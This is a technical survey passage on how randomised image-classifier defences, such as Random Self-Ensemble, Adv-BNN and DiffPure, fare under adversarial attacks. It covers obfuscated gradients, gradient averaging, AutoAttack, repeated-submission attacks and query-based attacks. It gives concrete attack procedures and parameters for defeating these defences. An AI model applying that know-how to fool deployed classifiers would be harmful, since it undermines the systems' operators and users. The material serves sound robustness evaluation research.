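*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* is about defences that leave adversarial examples within the budget but stop gradient attacks from finding them. A defence has obfuscated gradients if its design makes the gradient useless to an attacker. Some defences contain a step with no derivative, some use a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes, and randomised defences have a gradient that changes from run to run. RSE can cause only the last of these problems, because its noise layers have a simple derivative.

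Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 whose inventors argued for white-box robustness without a proof. RSE was not among them. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, within the perturbation budgets the inventors had chosen.

The paper also lists warning signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

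- A single gradient step does more damage than many small ones.
- Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box attacks.
- Some accuracy survives however large the perturbation is.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

### The fate of stochastic activation pruning

One of the broken defences, stochastic activation pruning, closely resembles RSE because its randomness is also inside the network and stays on at prediction time. It sets some hidden values in each layer to zero at random, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest.

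Its inventors had tested it only with a single step along the gradient of one random pass. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took many steps and averaged the gradient over 10 random passes at each step. They also had to stop the gradients from exploding, which happened because the defence divided by numbers close to zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at an L∞ budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, which is about 8/255. Accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all 10 passes.

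Another of the nine defences resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. Its inventors had attacked it with a small, fixed set of random patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had considered a larger set computationally impossible. Their attack was weak because its perturbations worked on those patterns but failed on new ones. An attack that drew new patterns at every step reduced the accuracy to 0%.

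These results may not carry over to RSE. Pruning was designed for networks that were already trained, whereas RSE trains with its noise, and part of the benefit of noisy training can remain when the noise is off. The results do show that a single-step or single-draw test is weak evidence of a randomised network's robustness.

### Averaging the gradient

The attack that broke both defences uses expectation over transformation (EOT). It works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

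∇ₓE[L(f_ε(x), y)] = E[∇ₓL(f_ε(x), y)] ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓL(f_εₖ(x), y)

Here f_ε is the network with noise draw ε, and K is the number of draws. Combined with PGD, the attack on RSE goes as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Draw fresh noise for every noise layer, run the network on the current image, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
3. Repeat the previous step until there are K gradients, and average them.
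4. Take an ordinary PGD step with the average gradient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the chosen number of steps.
6. Classify the final image with new noise and as many passes as the defender uses.

The attacker needs to know how the noise is distributed, but not which noise the defender will draw. With 100 steps and K = 20 noise samples per step, the attack takes 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 100 for ordinary PGD. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a defence should get no credit for this extra computation, since a network is no more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

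The attacker also has to choose what to average. With the formula above, the attacker raises the mean loss of the noisy passes, but RSE predicts from the mean probability. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one gets a probability of 0.9 in one pass and 0.1 in another. With the mean loss, each pass has an influence proportional to 1 − p, so the pass that is already wrong counts nine times as much as the one that is still right. If the attacker averages the probabilities before computing the loss, the influence is proportional to p(1 − p), and both passes count equally.

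### What more draws buy

Averaging K independent draws divides the variance of the gradient by K. For example, suppose that the true gradient for some colour value is 1, and that individual noisy passes scatter around it with a standard deviation of 3. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the important thing is how often the average is positive:

| Draws per step (K) | Variance | Standard deviation | Right sign |
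|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.34 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 85% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 93% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 99.96% |

The first nine extra draws add 22 percentage points and the next ten add 8, so an attacker gets most of the benefit from a modest K unless the gradients are much noisier than in this example.

Many steps with one draw each can also cancel the noise, as Liu and colleagues argue in the appendix to Adv-BNN, but only if the steps are small. In the example, a single-draw step moves the value the right way 63% of the time and the wrong way 37% of the time. If each step is a quarter of the budget, the value keeps falling back from the edge. On average it gets only 67% of the way to the limit, however long the attack runs. Steps of one fortieth of the budget would take it 96% of the way. With 20 draws per step, the large steps already reach 98%. (This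 assumes that the true gradient stays the same throughout.)

If accuracy stops falling as the attack takes more steps, this does not prove that the attack has converged on the best perturbation. The attack may have settled some distance away, with the distance depending on the step size and the noise.

### RSE against averaged gradients

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested RSE itself and seven other models on CIFAR-10. They used publicly released code and pre-trained networks, and their white-box attacks followed the expected gradient against defences that randomised the gradient. The table gives some of their results for an L∞ budget of 8/255. The basic iterative method (BIM) is very similar to PGD but has no random start. TRADES is a later form of adversarial training.

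| Defence | Clean accuracy | White-box BIM | Transferred BIM | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.002 |
| RSE | 86.1% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 0.018 |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 0.030 |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 72.2% | 0.037 |

The last column gives the L∞ size of the smallest perturbation that BIM needed for the median image. It is about half a colour step without a defence, between 4 and 5 steps for RSE, and between 7 and 8 for PGD adversarial training. RSE therefore does protect the network, since an attacker who averages gradients still has to change the image about nine times as much as without a defence. But PGD adversarial training kept about twice as much accuracy under attack and had slightly higher clean accuracy. The networks came from different research groups and may not have the same architecture, which could account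 for some of the gap.

Under BIM, RSE did better than an ensemble of separately trained networks whose members had been trained to disagree. The ensemble kept 12.2% accuracy under that attack. Under a single gradient step, it kept 56.0% and RSE kept 29.0%, so a one-step test would have wrongly ranked the ensemble above RSE.

RSE shows few of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients in these results. The iterative attack was stronger than the single-step attack, as it should be, leaving 23.5% accuracy compared with 29.0%. The white-box attack was also much stronger than the best black-box attack, which left 48.6%. Dong and colleagues also report that the accuracy of all eight models fell to zero under iterative attacks as the budget grew. Most of the 23.5% does not seem to come from misleading gradients, although a stronger attack could still lower it.

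In the column for transferred examples, RSE surprisingly did worse than no defence at all. Dong and colleagues computed these perturbations on the TRADES network (and used the PGD-trained network to attack TRADES), so they exploit weaknesses of an adversarially trained network. RSE seems to share more of those weaknesses than an ordinary network does. Liu and colleagues measure this overlap as the damage done by transferred examples, as a fraction of the white-box damage. Calculated from the table, the fraction is 42% for RSE and 24% for the undefended network. In Liu and colleagues' own transfer tests, it was about 50 to 60% between RSE, adversarial training and Adv-BNN.

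Dziedzic and Krishnan measured how much it helps the attacker to average the gradient over the noise. They retrained RSE, which they call RobustNet, as a ResNet-20 with the published noise levels, and it reached 88% clean accuracy. Averaging the gradient over 10 noise draws at each step lowered the network's accuracy by about 10 percentage points more than ordinary 40-step PGD did. Further draws lowered it only a little more.

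They conclude that RSE does obfuscate its gradients by randomising them, and that EOT only partly overcomes this. The loss of 10 points clearly supports the first conclusion, but the levelling-off is weak evidence for the second. Accuracy would also level off if 10 draws already gave a good gradient and PGD could find no adversarial example for the remaining images. (There are also reasons why averaging might leave the attacker with some difficulty however large K is.)

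The two tests are reasonably consistent with the Adv-BNN paper, in which RSE kept roughly 31% accuracy at a budget of 0.035 against an attack that used one noise draw per step. Dong and colleagues found 23.5% with expected gradients at a slightly smaller budget, 0.031. The networks may differ, but Dziedzic and Krishnan's measurements suggest a gap of about this size.

RSE matched adversarial training in the Adv-BNN paper but was only half as robust as adversarial training in the independent benchmark, largely because the benchmark's adversarially trained network was stronger. That network kept 48.3% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031, while the one in the Adv-BNN paper kept 31.1% at 0.035.

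### PGD and C&W give different rankings

Dziedzic and Krishnan also compared RSE with adversarial training on the same ResNet-20 architecture. They trained the adversarial version on 7-step PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and it did better than RSE under PGD but worse under C&W. At c = 0.4, the average L2 distortion of the C&W attack was 0.63 against RSE and 0.57 against adversarial training, so RSE's lead was fairly small.

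The training probably explains part of this reversal. One network was adversarially trained against L∞ perturbations, the kind PGD produced. C&W minimises the L2 length of the perturbation, and Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so it does not favour the L∞ norm as that training does.

For a given c, C&W is also a weaker attack on RSE than on an otherwise identical network without noise. Its second term, c · g, pushes the image towards a wrong class only while the correct class is ahead. On the boundary of the averaged prediction, the correct class is ahead in about half of the noise draws, so the push is on average only half as strong as without noise. In the simplest case, where the correct class's lead falls linearly as the perturbation grows, the attacker needs twice as large a c to reach the boundary.

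The best results came from combining the two defences. Dziedzic and Krishnan added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 before every convolution layer and trained the network on PGD examples. Under both PGD and C&W, this network was more robust than one with adversarial training alone, and more robust than one that combined adversarial training with noise on the weights. This held on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. They also found the combination better on recordings of fetal heartbeats, where they used a much smaller network and weaker noise.

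### Why the Boundary attack fails

RSE did well against the Boundary attack, a black-box method that uses only the predicted label. The attack starts with a random image that the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original photograph until it is close to the decision boundary. It then moves the image along the boundary in small random steps, keeping each step that leaves the image misclassified and brings it closer to the photograph.

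In RSE, the label can change between two queries with the same image. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that only about 20% of the starting images were still misclassified when the main part of the attack began. They repeated the initialisation until every image in a batch had a usable starting point, then ran the attack for 25,000 iterations. The attack still failed, because each step depends on a single noisy label. If an image gets a wrong label in 30% of passes, the attack will treat it as adversarial in about 30% of queries, even though the averaged prediction is correct. It then continues from a point on the wrong side of the boundary.

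The Boundary attack's failure is weak evidence that RSE is robust. White-box attacks on the same kind of network show that the adversarial examples still exist, and the search fails only because its information is unreliable. Dziedzic and Krishnan note that testing each direction several times would partly solve the problem, but would take several times as many queries. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so if PGD leaves less accuracy than the Boundary attack, the Boundary attack's figure cannot count as RSE's robust accuracy.

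### Adv-BNN and the test that undid its lead

Liu and colleagues concluded that adding noise blindly to every layer, as RSE does, is not the best way to use randomness, so they designed Adv-BNN. Every weight in it has a Gaussian distribution, with its own mean and standard deviation learned in training, and each pass draws a new set of weights. An extra term in the loss keeps these distributions close to a simple prior distribution, which prevents training from reducing the noise to zero. The network also trains on PGD examples.

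Random weights without adversarial training gave no protection. Together they seemed to work very well. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies under PGD at five L∞ budgets:

| Defence | 0 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.3% | 58.3% | 31.1% | 15.5% | 10.3% |
| Adv-BNN | 79.7% | 68.7% | 45.4% | 26.9% | 18.6% |

Liu and colleagues raised the number of steps in their single-draw attack from 20 to as many as 1,000. Accuracy changed little, so they inferred that extra effort would hardly help an attacker. But taking more steps of the same size does not necessarily remove the effect of noisy gradients.

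In his test with averaged gradients, Zimmermann attacked the released STL-10 model for 150 steps and averaged 40 passes for each prediction. He also tuned the ordinary adversarial training that served as the baseline, which raised its accuracy at 0.035 from the 27.4% in the original paper to 30.6%. The results were as follows:

| Defence | No attack | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw | 0.07, averaged |
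|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 53.9% | 30.6% | same | 10.8% | same |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained on averaged attacks | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Averaging makes no difference to the first row because that network has no noise. At a budget of 0.035, the 7-point lead over adversarial training disappears. At 0.07, averaging removes more than half of Adv-BNN's accuracy and leaves it slightly below the baseline. The single-draw attack therefore overestimated robustness more at the larger budget.

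Training Adv-BNN on averaged attacks gave it a small lead again, but Zimmermann notes that the choice of training settings could explain that lead. The network also lost nearly 7 points of clean accuracy. He does not say how many draws he averaged, so averaging more might lower the figures further.

The comment covers only STL-10, because problems in the published code kept Zimmermann from testing the other datasets. The 14-point lead on CIFAR-10 is twice as large as the one that vanished on STL-10, so some of it might remain under a stronger attack. But relying on that lead without a test would be unwise, since it was measured with the same single-draw attack.

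### AutoAttack on noisy networks

The standard version of AutoAttack suits networks that always give the same output for the same input. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes it as a combination of two forms of PGD that choose their own step sizes, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients. One of the PGD versions uses a loss that does not change when all logits are multiplied by the same number, so a network cannot look more robust just because its logits are smaller, as it can with C&W.

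Croce and Hein also tested several randomised defences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The closest to RSE, which they did not test, was an ensemble of five adversarially trained residual networks with Gaussian noise in their hidden layers. Its robust accuracy was originally reported as 51.5%, but AutoAttack reduced this to 45.6%. In the same study, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has no noise, kept 44.0%. The noisy ensemble's robust accuracy was therefore less than 2 points higher, while its clean accuracy was almost 5 points lower (82.4% compared with 87.1%). The architectures differ, but the comparison suggests that adding hidden noise to adversarial training may improve robustness only slightly.

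Other kinds of randomised defence lost far more accuracy. A method that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image fell from 40.8% to 18.2% accuracy, and from 52.8% to 26.3% when combined with adversarial training. A classifier that also models the images themselves fell from 47.6% to 9.9%.

Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, did very little against these networks. It left the noisy ensemble with 78.6% accuracy, while the stronger of AutoAttack's two PGD versions left 48.8% on its own. AutoAttack's "random" mode, meant for randomised networks, uses only the two PGD versions and averages over 20 noise draws at each step.

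AutoAttack can be too weak even when it averages its gradients over random draws. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) applied AutoAttack's standard mode, with 10 draws per gradient, to networks that transform each image at random. The networks kept much higher accuracy under this attack than under a simpler EOT attack, on both CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. The defence gave substantial robustness on CIFAR-10 but very little on the ImageNet subset, so a good result on small images may not hold for larger ones.

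### What researchers test now

A sound test of a randomised defence now combines several attacks, because any one of them can badly overestimate robustness. One such defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an accuracy of 71.29% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under the random mode of AutoAttack. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) reports only 46.84% or 51.13% at the same budget, depending on the size of the classifier. It uses PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, which takes 4,000 passes per image. Zhang and colleagues tested their own defence, which detects and cleans altered images, with both this PGD attack and AutoAttack, and reported the lower accuracy.

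Habibi and colleagues built a network whose hidden units behave like coupled oscillators with random starting states. Neither its training nor its predictions involve Gaussian noise layers, so it is a distant relative of RSE, but the test is a useful example of current practice. The clean accuracy is 86.81%, and the attacks at 8/255 left the following:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
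| PGD, 10 steps, K = 5 | 79.80% |
| PGD, 100 steps, K = 5 | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack, random mode, K = 20 | 76.63% |
| PGD examples transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

The paper's main accuracy figure is 76.63%, which would be higher than that of any model Bunzel counted on RobustBench. But the transferred examples do more damage than the white-box attacks, even though they were made without using the target network. This is a classic sign of obfuscated gradients, and it means that the robust accuracy is at most 70.59%. Habibi and colleagues take it as a good sign that Square Attack does less damage than the white-box attacks. The paper acknowledges that a stronger adaptive attack might lower the accuracy further, and treats RobustBench results only as context because they come from a different test.

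The test increases the number of steps but not K. A better check would run the same attack at several values of K, such as 1, 5, 20 and 100, to see whether accuracy stops falling. If accuracy is still falling at the largest K, the result mainly reflects the attacker's computing budget.

The K required depends on how well the gradients from different draws agree. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, call this agreement "gradient consensus" and measure it with the squared cosine of the angle between two gradients. They argue that EOT succeeds because most randomised defences leave the gradients fairly well aligned. Their defence chooses at random among small image filters trained so that their gradients point in different directions. This makes each gradient less useful for fooling the other filters, but the average gradient remains, so a test of such a defence needs an especially large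 K. They tested DRIFT with PGD and EOT, AutoAttack, Square Attack and transferred examples, among others.

For a deterministic network, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend counting an image as broken if any of several attacks fools the network. With a noisy network, this rule can count chance errors as successful attacks. If an image gets the correct label in 95% of single passes, four ineffective attacks, each checked on one pass, have a 19% chance of "breaking" it. The final images therefore need a separate test with new noise and the defender's usual number of passes.

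The published tests described here do not cover all of this for RSE. Dong and colleagues used expected gradients, transfer and several black-box attacks, but not AutoAttack, which did not exist yet. Dziedzic and Krishnan varied the number of draws but relied on PGD and C&W. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would need 40 million forward and backward passes. For a network as small as RSE's VGG16, that would probably take a few hours on one modern graphics card.

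## Why does averaging not remove all the attacker's difficulty?

An attacker who averages gradients over many noise draws learns to fool the average network, but the defender classifies the finished image with new noise that the attacker could not have known. Däubener and Fischer analyse this mismatch for any classifier that averages random forward passes, including RSE.

### The angle between attack and prediction

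Suppose the attacker computes a perturbation δ from one set of noise draws and the defender classifies the altered image with another set. In the defender's passes, let m_c be the correct class's lead over a wrong class c on the original image, and let g_c be the gradient that points in the direction in which this lead shrinks fastest. Däubener and Fischer assume that every class score is a linear function of the image and that both sets of draws classify the original correctly. The altered image then keeps its label exactly when

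m_c / (‖g_c‖₂ · cos α_c) > ‖δ‖₂

for every wrong class c, where α_c is the angle between δ and g_c. If the angle is 90° or more, class c never overtakes, however long the perturbation is.

For example, if the lead is 2 and the gradient has length 4, the boundary is 0.5 away for an attacker who moves in the perfect direction. If the attacker's direction is off by 60°, the cosine is 0.5, so the boundary is 1.0 away and a perturbation of length 0.8 fails. A bigger lead or a shorter gradient protects any network, but the angle matters mainly for random ones, because an attacker can compute g_c exactly if the network is fixed.

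The angle grows with the variance of the gradient from draw to draw, and shrinks as the mean gradient gets longer. Däubener and Fischer could not derive a formula for it, but they checked the pattern on 10,000 pairs of random 1,000-dimensional vectors. In so many dimensions, two purely random vectors are almost perpendicular, so gradients that are mostly noise point in largely unrelated directions.

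A rough formula is enough to show what the number of draws does. Let v be the squared length of the noise in a single-draw gradient, divided by the squared length of the mean gradient. If the attacker takes one gradient step using K draws and the defender predicts with n draws, then

cos α ≈ 1/√((1 + v/K)(1 + v/n))

Däubener and Fischer's measurements give a v of about 1 for one of their networks, which had Gaussian noise on its input. The table uses that value and gives lengths as multiples of the mean gradient's length.

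| Attack draws (K) | Prediction draws (n) | Angle | ‖g‖ | ‖g‖ · cos α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60° | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 100 | 45° | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 1 | 45° | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 8° | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column is the rate at which the perturbation reduces the correct class's lead. It depends on the attacker's draws but not on the defender's. With more prediction draws, the angle shrinks but the gradient also gets shorter, and Däubener and Fischer prove that these two effects cancel on average.

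They also conclude that an attacker can reduce the advantage of randomness but never fully cancel it, because some angle remains even with unlimited attack draws, but this overstates the protection. In the third row the angle is still 45°, yet the lead shrinks on average as fast as it would against the exact average network. The lead still varies around that average from one prediction to the next, so an attack that should just succeed sometimes fails, and vice versa.

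### More draws for the attack, more draws for the prediction

Däubener and Fischer tested this on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and on CIFAR-10. The clothing classifiers had two hidden layers of 128 units, with either random weights or Gaussian noise on the input. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were residual networks that kept dropout on at prediction time. Most attacks used a single gradient step with an L2 budget.

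Accuracy under attack fell for all the networks as the number of attack draws rose from 1 to 100. The same happened with 100-step PGD. Among similar networks, those with more variable predictions had larger angles and resisted the attacks better.

The number of prediction draws mattered much less. These are the accuracies when the attack used 100 draws, with perturbations of length 1.5 on the clothing pictures and 0.3 on CIFAR-10:

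| Network | Clean, 1 draw | Clean, 100 draws | Attacked, 1 draw | Attacked, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, Bayesian training | 83.03% | 85.21% | 35.76% | 36.50% |
| Random weights, maximum likelihood | 79.15% | 85.72% | 44.67% | 47.96% |
| Input noise, variance 0.1 | 85.76% | 88.27% | 40.63% | 39.67% |
| Dropout of 60%, CIFAR-10 | 92.68% | 93.69% | 47.18% | 47.02% |

For every network but the second, the extra passes improved clean accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points and changed robust accuracy by less than 1 point. The second network is a partial exception, as its accuracy under attack rose by about 3 points.

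Averaging can leave total accuracy stable while correcting the predictions for some images and making others wrong. These changes roughly cancel when the attack fools about half of the test set. For RSE, they must cancel at some attack strength between the weak attacks, where averaging helped, and the strong ones, where it hurt.

None of these networks has RSE's noise layers. The most similar ones add noise only to the input and are far smaller than VGG16. The same geometry should apply to RSE, but the size of the angle depends on how much RSE's gradients vary.

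### Is EOT only a transfer attack?

EOT attacks the average network. If the defender then predicts from a single random pass, the attacker faces a different function from the one the attack was optimised against. Liu and Wei (2025) therefore describe EOT as a transfer attack in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, which studies diffusion-based purification, the approach DiffPure uses to clean images.

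They measured how well attack directions agree, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Perturbations that PGD computed under two different noise draws had a correlation of only 0.08. Between an EOT perturbation and the best one for a given draw, it was 0.17. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they found the following accuracies for a purifier whose clean accuracy was 86%:

| Attack | Accuracy |
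|---|---|
| PGD on one fixed draw, tested on a different draw | 77.4% |
| PGD with new noise at every step | 71.9% |
| PGD with EOT | 59.3% |
| PGD on one fixed draw, tested on the same draw | 23.7% |

On ImageNet at 4/255, holding the noise fixed lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%, while EOT lowered it only to 59.0%. Liu and Wei call the accuracy that remains with fixed noise the "bona fide" robustness and attribute the rest to misleading gradients.

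Liu and Wei give a sharper version of Däubener and Fischer's angle argument, in which the successful directions around an image form a small cap on a sphere. A perturbation works if it points into the cap and fails otherwise. They tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a classifier without noise by gradually rotating random perturbations towards the adversarial direction. For most images accuracy dropped abruptly, as expected if the cap has a clear edge. An EOT perturbation with a correlation of 0.17 will usually miss the cap for the defender's next noise draw.

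The attacker in the 23.7% result knows which noise the defender will draw next, which a good random number generator can prevent. Drawing fresh noise instead of using fixed noise gives real protection against an attacker with a single attempt, as long as no better attack on the random version exists.

*ADBM* (2024) found a better attack on DiffPure. It used exact gradients and many more EOT draws and steps, and reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83%, at which point more draws or steps no longer helped. The two studies used different purifiers, so comparing their figures gives only a rough estimate, but about half of the apparent benefit of fresh noise seems to have come from attacks that were too weak.

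RSE should have much less of this remaining difficulty, and Liu and Wei's measurements suggest why. In their purifier, the internal noise affected the output about 170 times as much as the changes to the image did, and each prediction used one draw of that noise. RSE averages up to 50 passes, so the function that EOT attacks is nearly the one that makes the prediction.

### What happens when smoothing reuses its noise

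Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested whether unpredictable noise makes randomized smoothing, which resembles RSE's first noise layer, more robust. They made a deterministic version that uses the same noise vectors for every prediction, and ran PGD on both versions. The results differed with very few noisy copies per prediction, but from about five copies onwards the two were equally robust, even though the attacker knew the deterministic version's exact noise. They conclude that the robustness comes from combining several noisy copies, and that the noise's unpredictability adds nothing.

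Their results for DiffPure seem to contradict Liu and Wei's. Accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and still 67% with fixed noise, so they credit most of the robustness to the deterministic cleaning step. However, they fixed only the noise added at the start, whereas Liu and Wei also fixed the noise in the cleaning steps. The 88% is also barely below DiffPure's clean accuracy of about 91%, so the attack cannot have been a strong test of either version.

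Fixing the noise invalidates the usual smoothing certificate, because the attacker can tune the perturbation to the particular noise vectors in use. Lucas and colleagues still advise designers to avoid randomness where they can, and otherwise to test a deterministic version of the defence as well. Some later defences don't use fresh noise. *PurSAMERE* (2026) purifies images deterministically and gives the attacker the random number generator and its seed. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* also trains its classifiers on the same fixed draws they use for prediction, which improves their accuracy.

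### Repeated attempts

Fresh noise gives the attacker a new chance with every submission. If an altered image fools the classifier with probability q, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With q = 10%, this is 88% after 20 attempts. The attacker needs no gradients for this and only has to submit the same file again. If the defender reused the same noise every time, all 20 submissions would get the same answer. (The attacker could still try slightly different images.)

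Averaging helps here, but not for every image. The table assumes two classes and a majority vote, which is close to what RSE does:

| Passes that are wrong | Passes per prediction | Wrong predictions | Fooled at least once in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 88% |
| 10% | 3 | 2.8% | 43% |
| 10% | 51 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 45% | 51 | 24% | over 99% |

The last row is the dangerous case because the averaged network classifies the image correctly, and a test with a single prediction would probably count it as robust. But the image is so close to a tie that the noise can sometimes produce a wrong prediction, even though the attacker hasn't pushed the image across the decision boundary.

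Lucas and colleagues call the effect of repeated attempts on a randomized defence the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. In their test, the attacker did not alter the images. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and combined them into predictions, varying the number of copies per prediction. When an image counted as correct only if every attempt classified it correctly, randomized smoothing always did worse than its deterministic counterpart, even with the 100 copies per prediction used in the original smoothing work.

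The risk is much larger for defences that predict from one draw. Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer* (2024), perturbed images within a budget of 8/255 and submitted each one to DiffPure ten times. For 46.3% of the images, some attempts succeeded and others failed. Robustness was 59.6% against one attempt and 41.7% against ten. Even on unaltered images, accuracy fell from 91.0% for an average prediction to 76.6% when all ten had to be right.

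Wang and colleagues also improved the attack. When only some noise draws share a weakness, the gradients from different draws partly cancel in the EOT average. The improved attack estimates which draws a single perturbation could fool together and gives those draws' gradients more weight. At 4/255, this lowered DiffPure's average accuracy from 69.8% under PGD with EOT to 66.6%, and its accuracy over repeated attempts from 41.0% to 35.2%.

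Researchers disagree about which of these numbers to report. *DiffBreak* argues that testing a single random purification is improper, and that diffusion-based purification collapses once the attacker can resubmit an input. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) treats such a defence as the deterministic classifier that infinitely many draws would give, and uses enough draws to make the predictions nearly stable. The first approach suits a face-recognition login, where the attacker needs only one success. The second is closer to how RSE is defined, but only if the deployed system runs as many passes as the test did.

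### One random draw or an average?

Predicting from one pass takes less computation than averaging over several, and there seemed to be a game-theoretic reason to prefer it. Pinot and colleagues reported in 2020 that choosing at random between adversarially trained networks gave 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this gain came from testing with the wrong attack. Suppose an ensemble has two linear classifiers with perpendicular boundaries, each at a distance of 0.9 from the image, and the attacker's L2 budget is 1. Moving straight towards either boundary fools that classifier, so a random choice between the two is wrong half the time. The averaged gradient points between the boundaries, and a step of length 1 in that direction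 moves the image only 0.71 closer to each. This fools neither classifier, so the measured accuracy is 100% instead of 50%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack adjusts the perturbation to fool each classifier in the ensemble in turn, keeping a change only if the ensemble's overall accuracy does not rise. Under this attack, the random ensembles were less robust than a single adversarially trained network. Tests of noisy networks that predict from a single pass could also overstate robustness by using too weak an attack.

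If the defender in the example averages the two scores instead, the result is correct 100% of the time, because the averaged boundary is 1.27 away. But averaging is not always better than choosing a classifier at random. If a perturbation makes one classifier confidently wrong and leaves the other barely right, the average is wrong every time, while a random choice is wrong only half the time.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the exact condition under which a random choice between two classifiers beats using the better one alone. Let η₁ and η₂ be their error rates under attack, and let P be the share of images for which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same perturbation. Randomness helps only if P is greater than |η₁ − η₂|. The best policy is then a fair coin, with an error rate of

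½(η₁ + η₂ − P)

With error rates of 50% and 54% and P = 20%, the coin lowers the error to 42%. It can never lower the error below half of the larger error rate, which is 27% here. In practice P is hard to raise, because perturbations that fool one network tend to fool others. RSE's noisy passes share their weights, so a perturbation that fools one pass is probably even more likely to fool the others.

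*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi et al., 2023) proves that with only two classes, for any random rule, some deterministic rule does at least as well under attack. Let p(x) be the probability that a noisy pass labels image x "ship". Answering from one pass is equivalent to picking a random threshold t between 0 and 1 and answering "ship" if p(x) is above t. The best attack on a picture of a ship is the altered image with the lowest p, whatever t is, so the attacker doesn't need to know t. The random rule's error under attack is therefore the average of the errors at each fixed threshold, and at least one threshold must do as well as that average. For noise on the input, the deterministic rule with that threshold is randomized smoothing with an adjustable threshold. The best threshold need not be one half, so the theorem does not guarantee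 that RSE's ordinary average beats a single pass.

The argument fails with three or more classes. Suppose pictures of a cat, a dog and a fox are so similar that an attacker can alter any two of them into the same image, but not all three. A deterministic classifier must give each of the three shared images one label. If it labels both of the cat's shared images "cat", it gets the altered dog and fox wrong, so at most one picture in three is safe. A classifier that tosses a coin between the two possible labels is right half the time for every picture. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study such cases and concludes that randomness can play a crucial role.

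Two photographs from different classes are rarely close enough that an attacker could alter both into the same image within a budget of 8/255. Even if they were, RSE would lose most of the benefit of randomness by averaging its predictions.

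## Does hidden noise stop attackers who can only query the model?

Companies that offer image classification over the internet normally keep their networks' weights secret, so an attacker has to use the answers to queries to work out how to change an image. This often takes hundreds or thousands of queries with nearly identical images. Random noise much weaker than RSE's makes the answers fluctuate enough that the attacker can no longer compare them reliably.

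### Searching with scores or labels

A score-based attack uses the probabilities or logits that the model returns. Like the Carlini and Wagner attack, most score-based attacks are designed to reduce L(x), the correct class's lead over the runner-up. Decision-based attacks use only the returned label.

NES, short for natural evolution strategies, is a score-based attack that estimates the gradient. It picks a random direction u, queries the image before and after a small step of size s, and computes

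u · (L(x + s·u) − L(x)) / s

The average of this quantity over many directions approximates the gradient, which the attack then follows in ordinary PGD steps.

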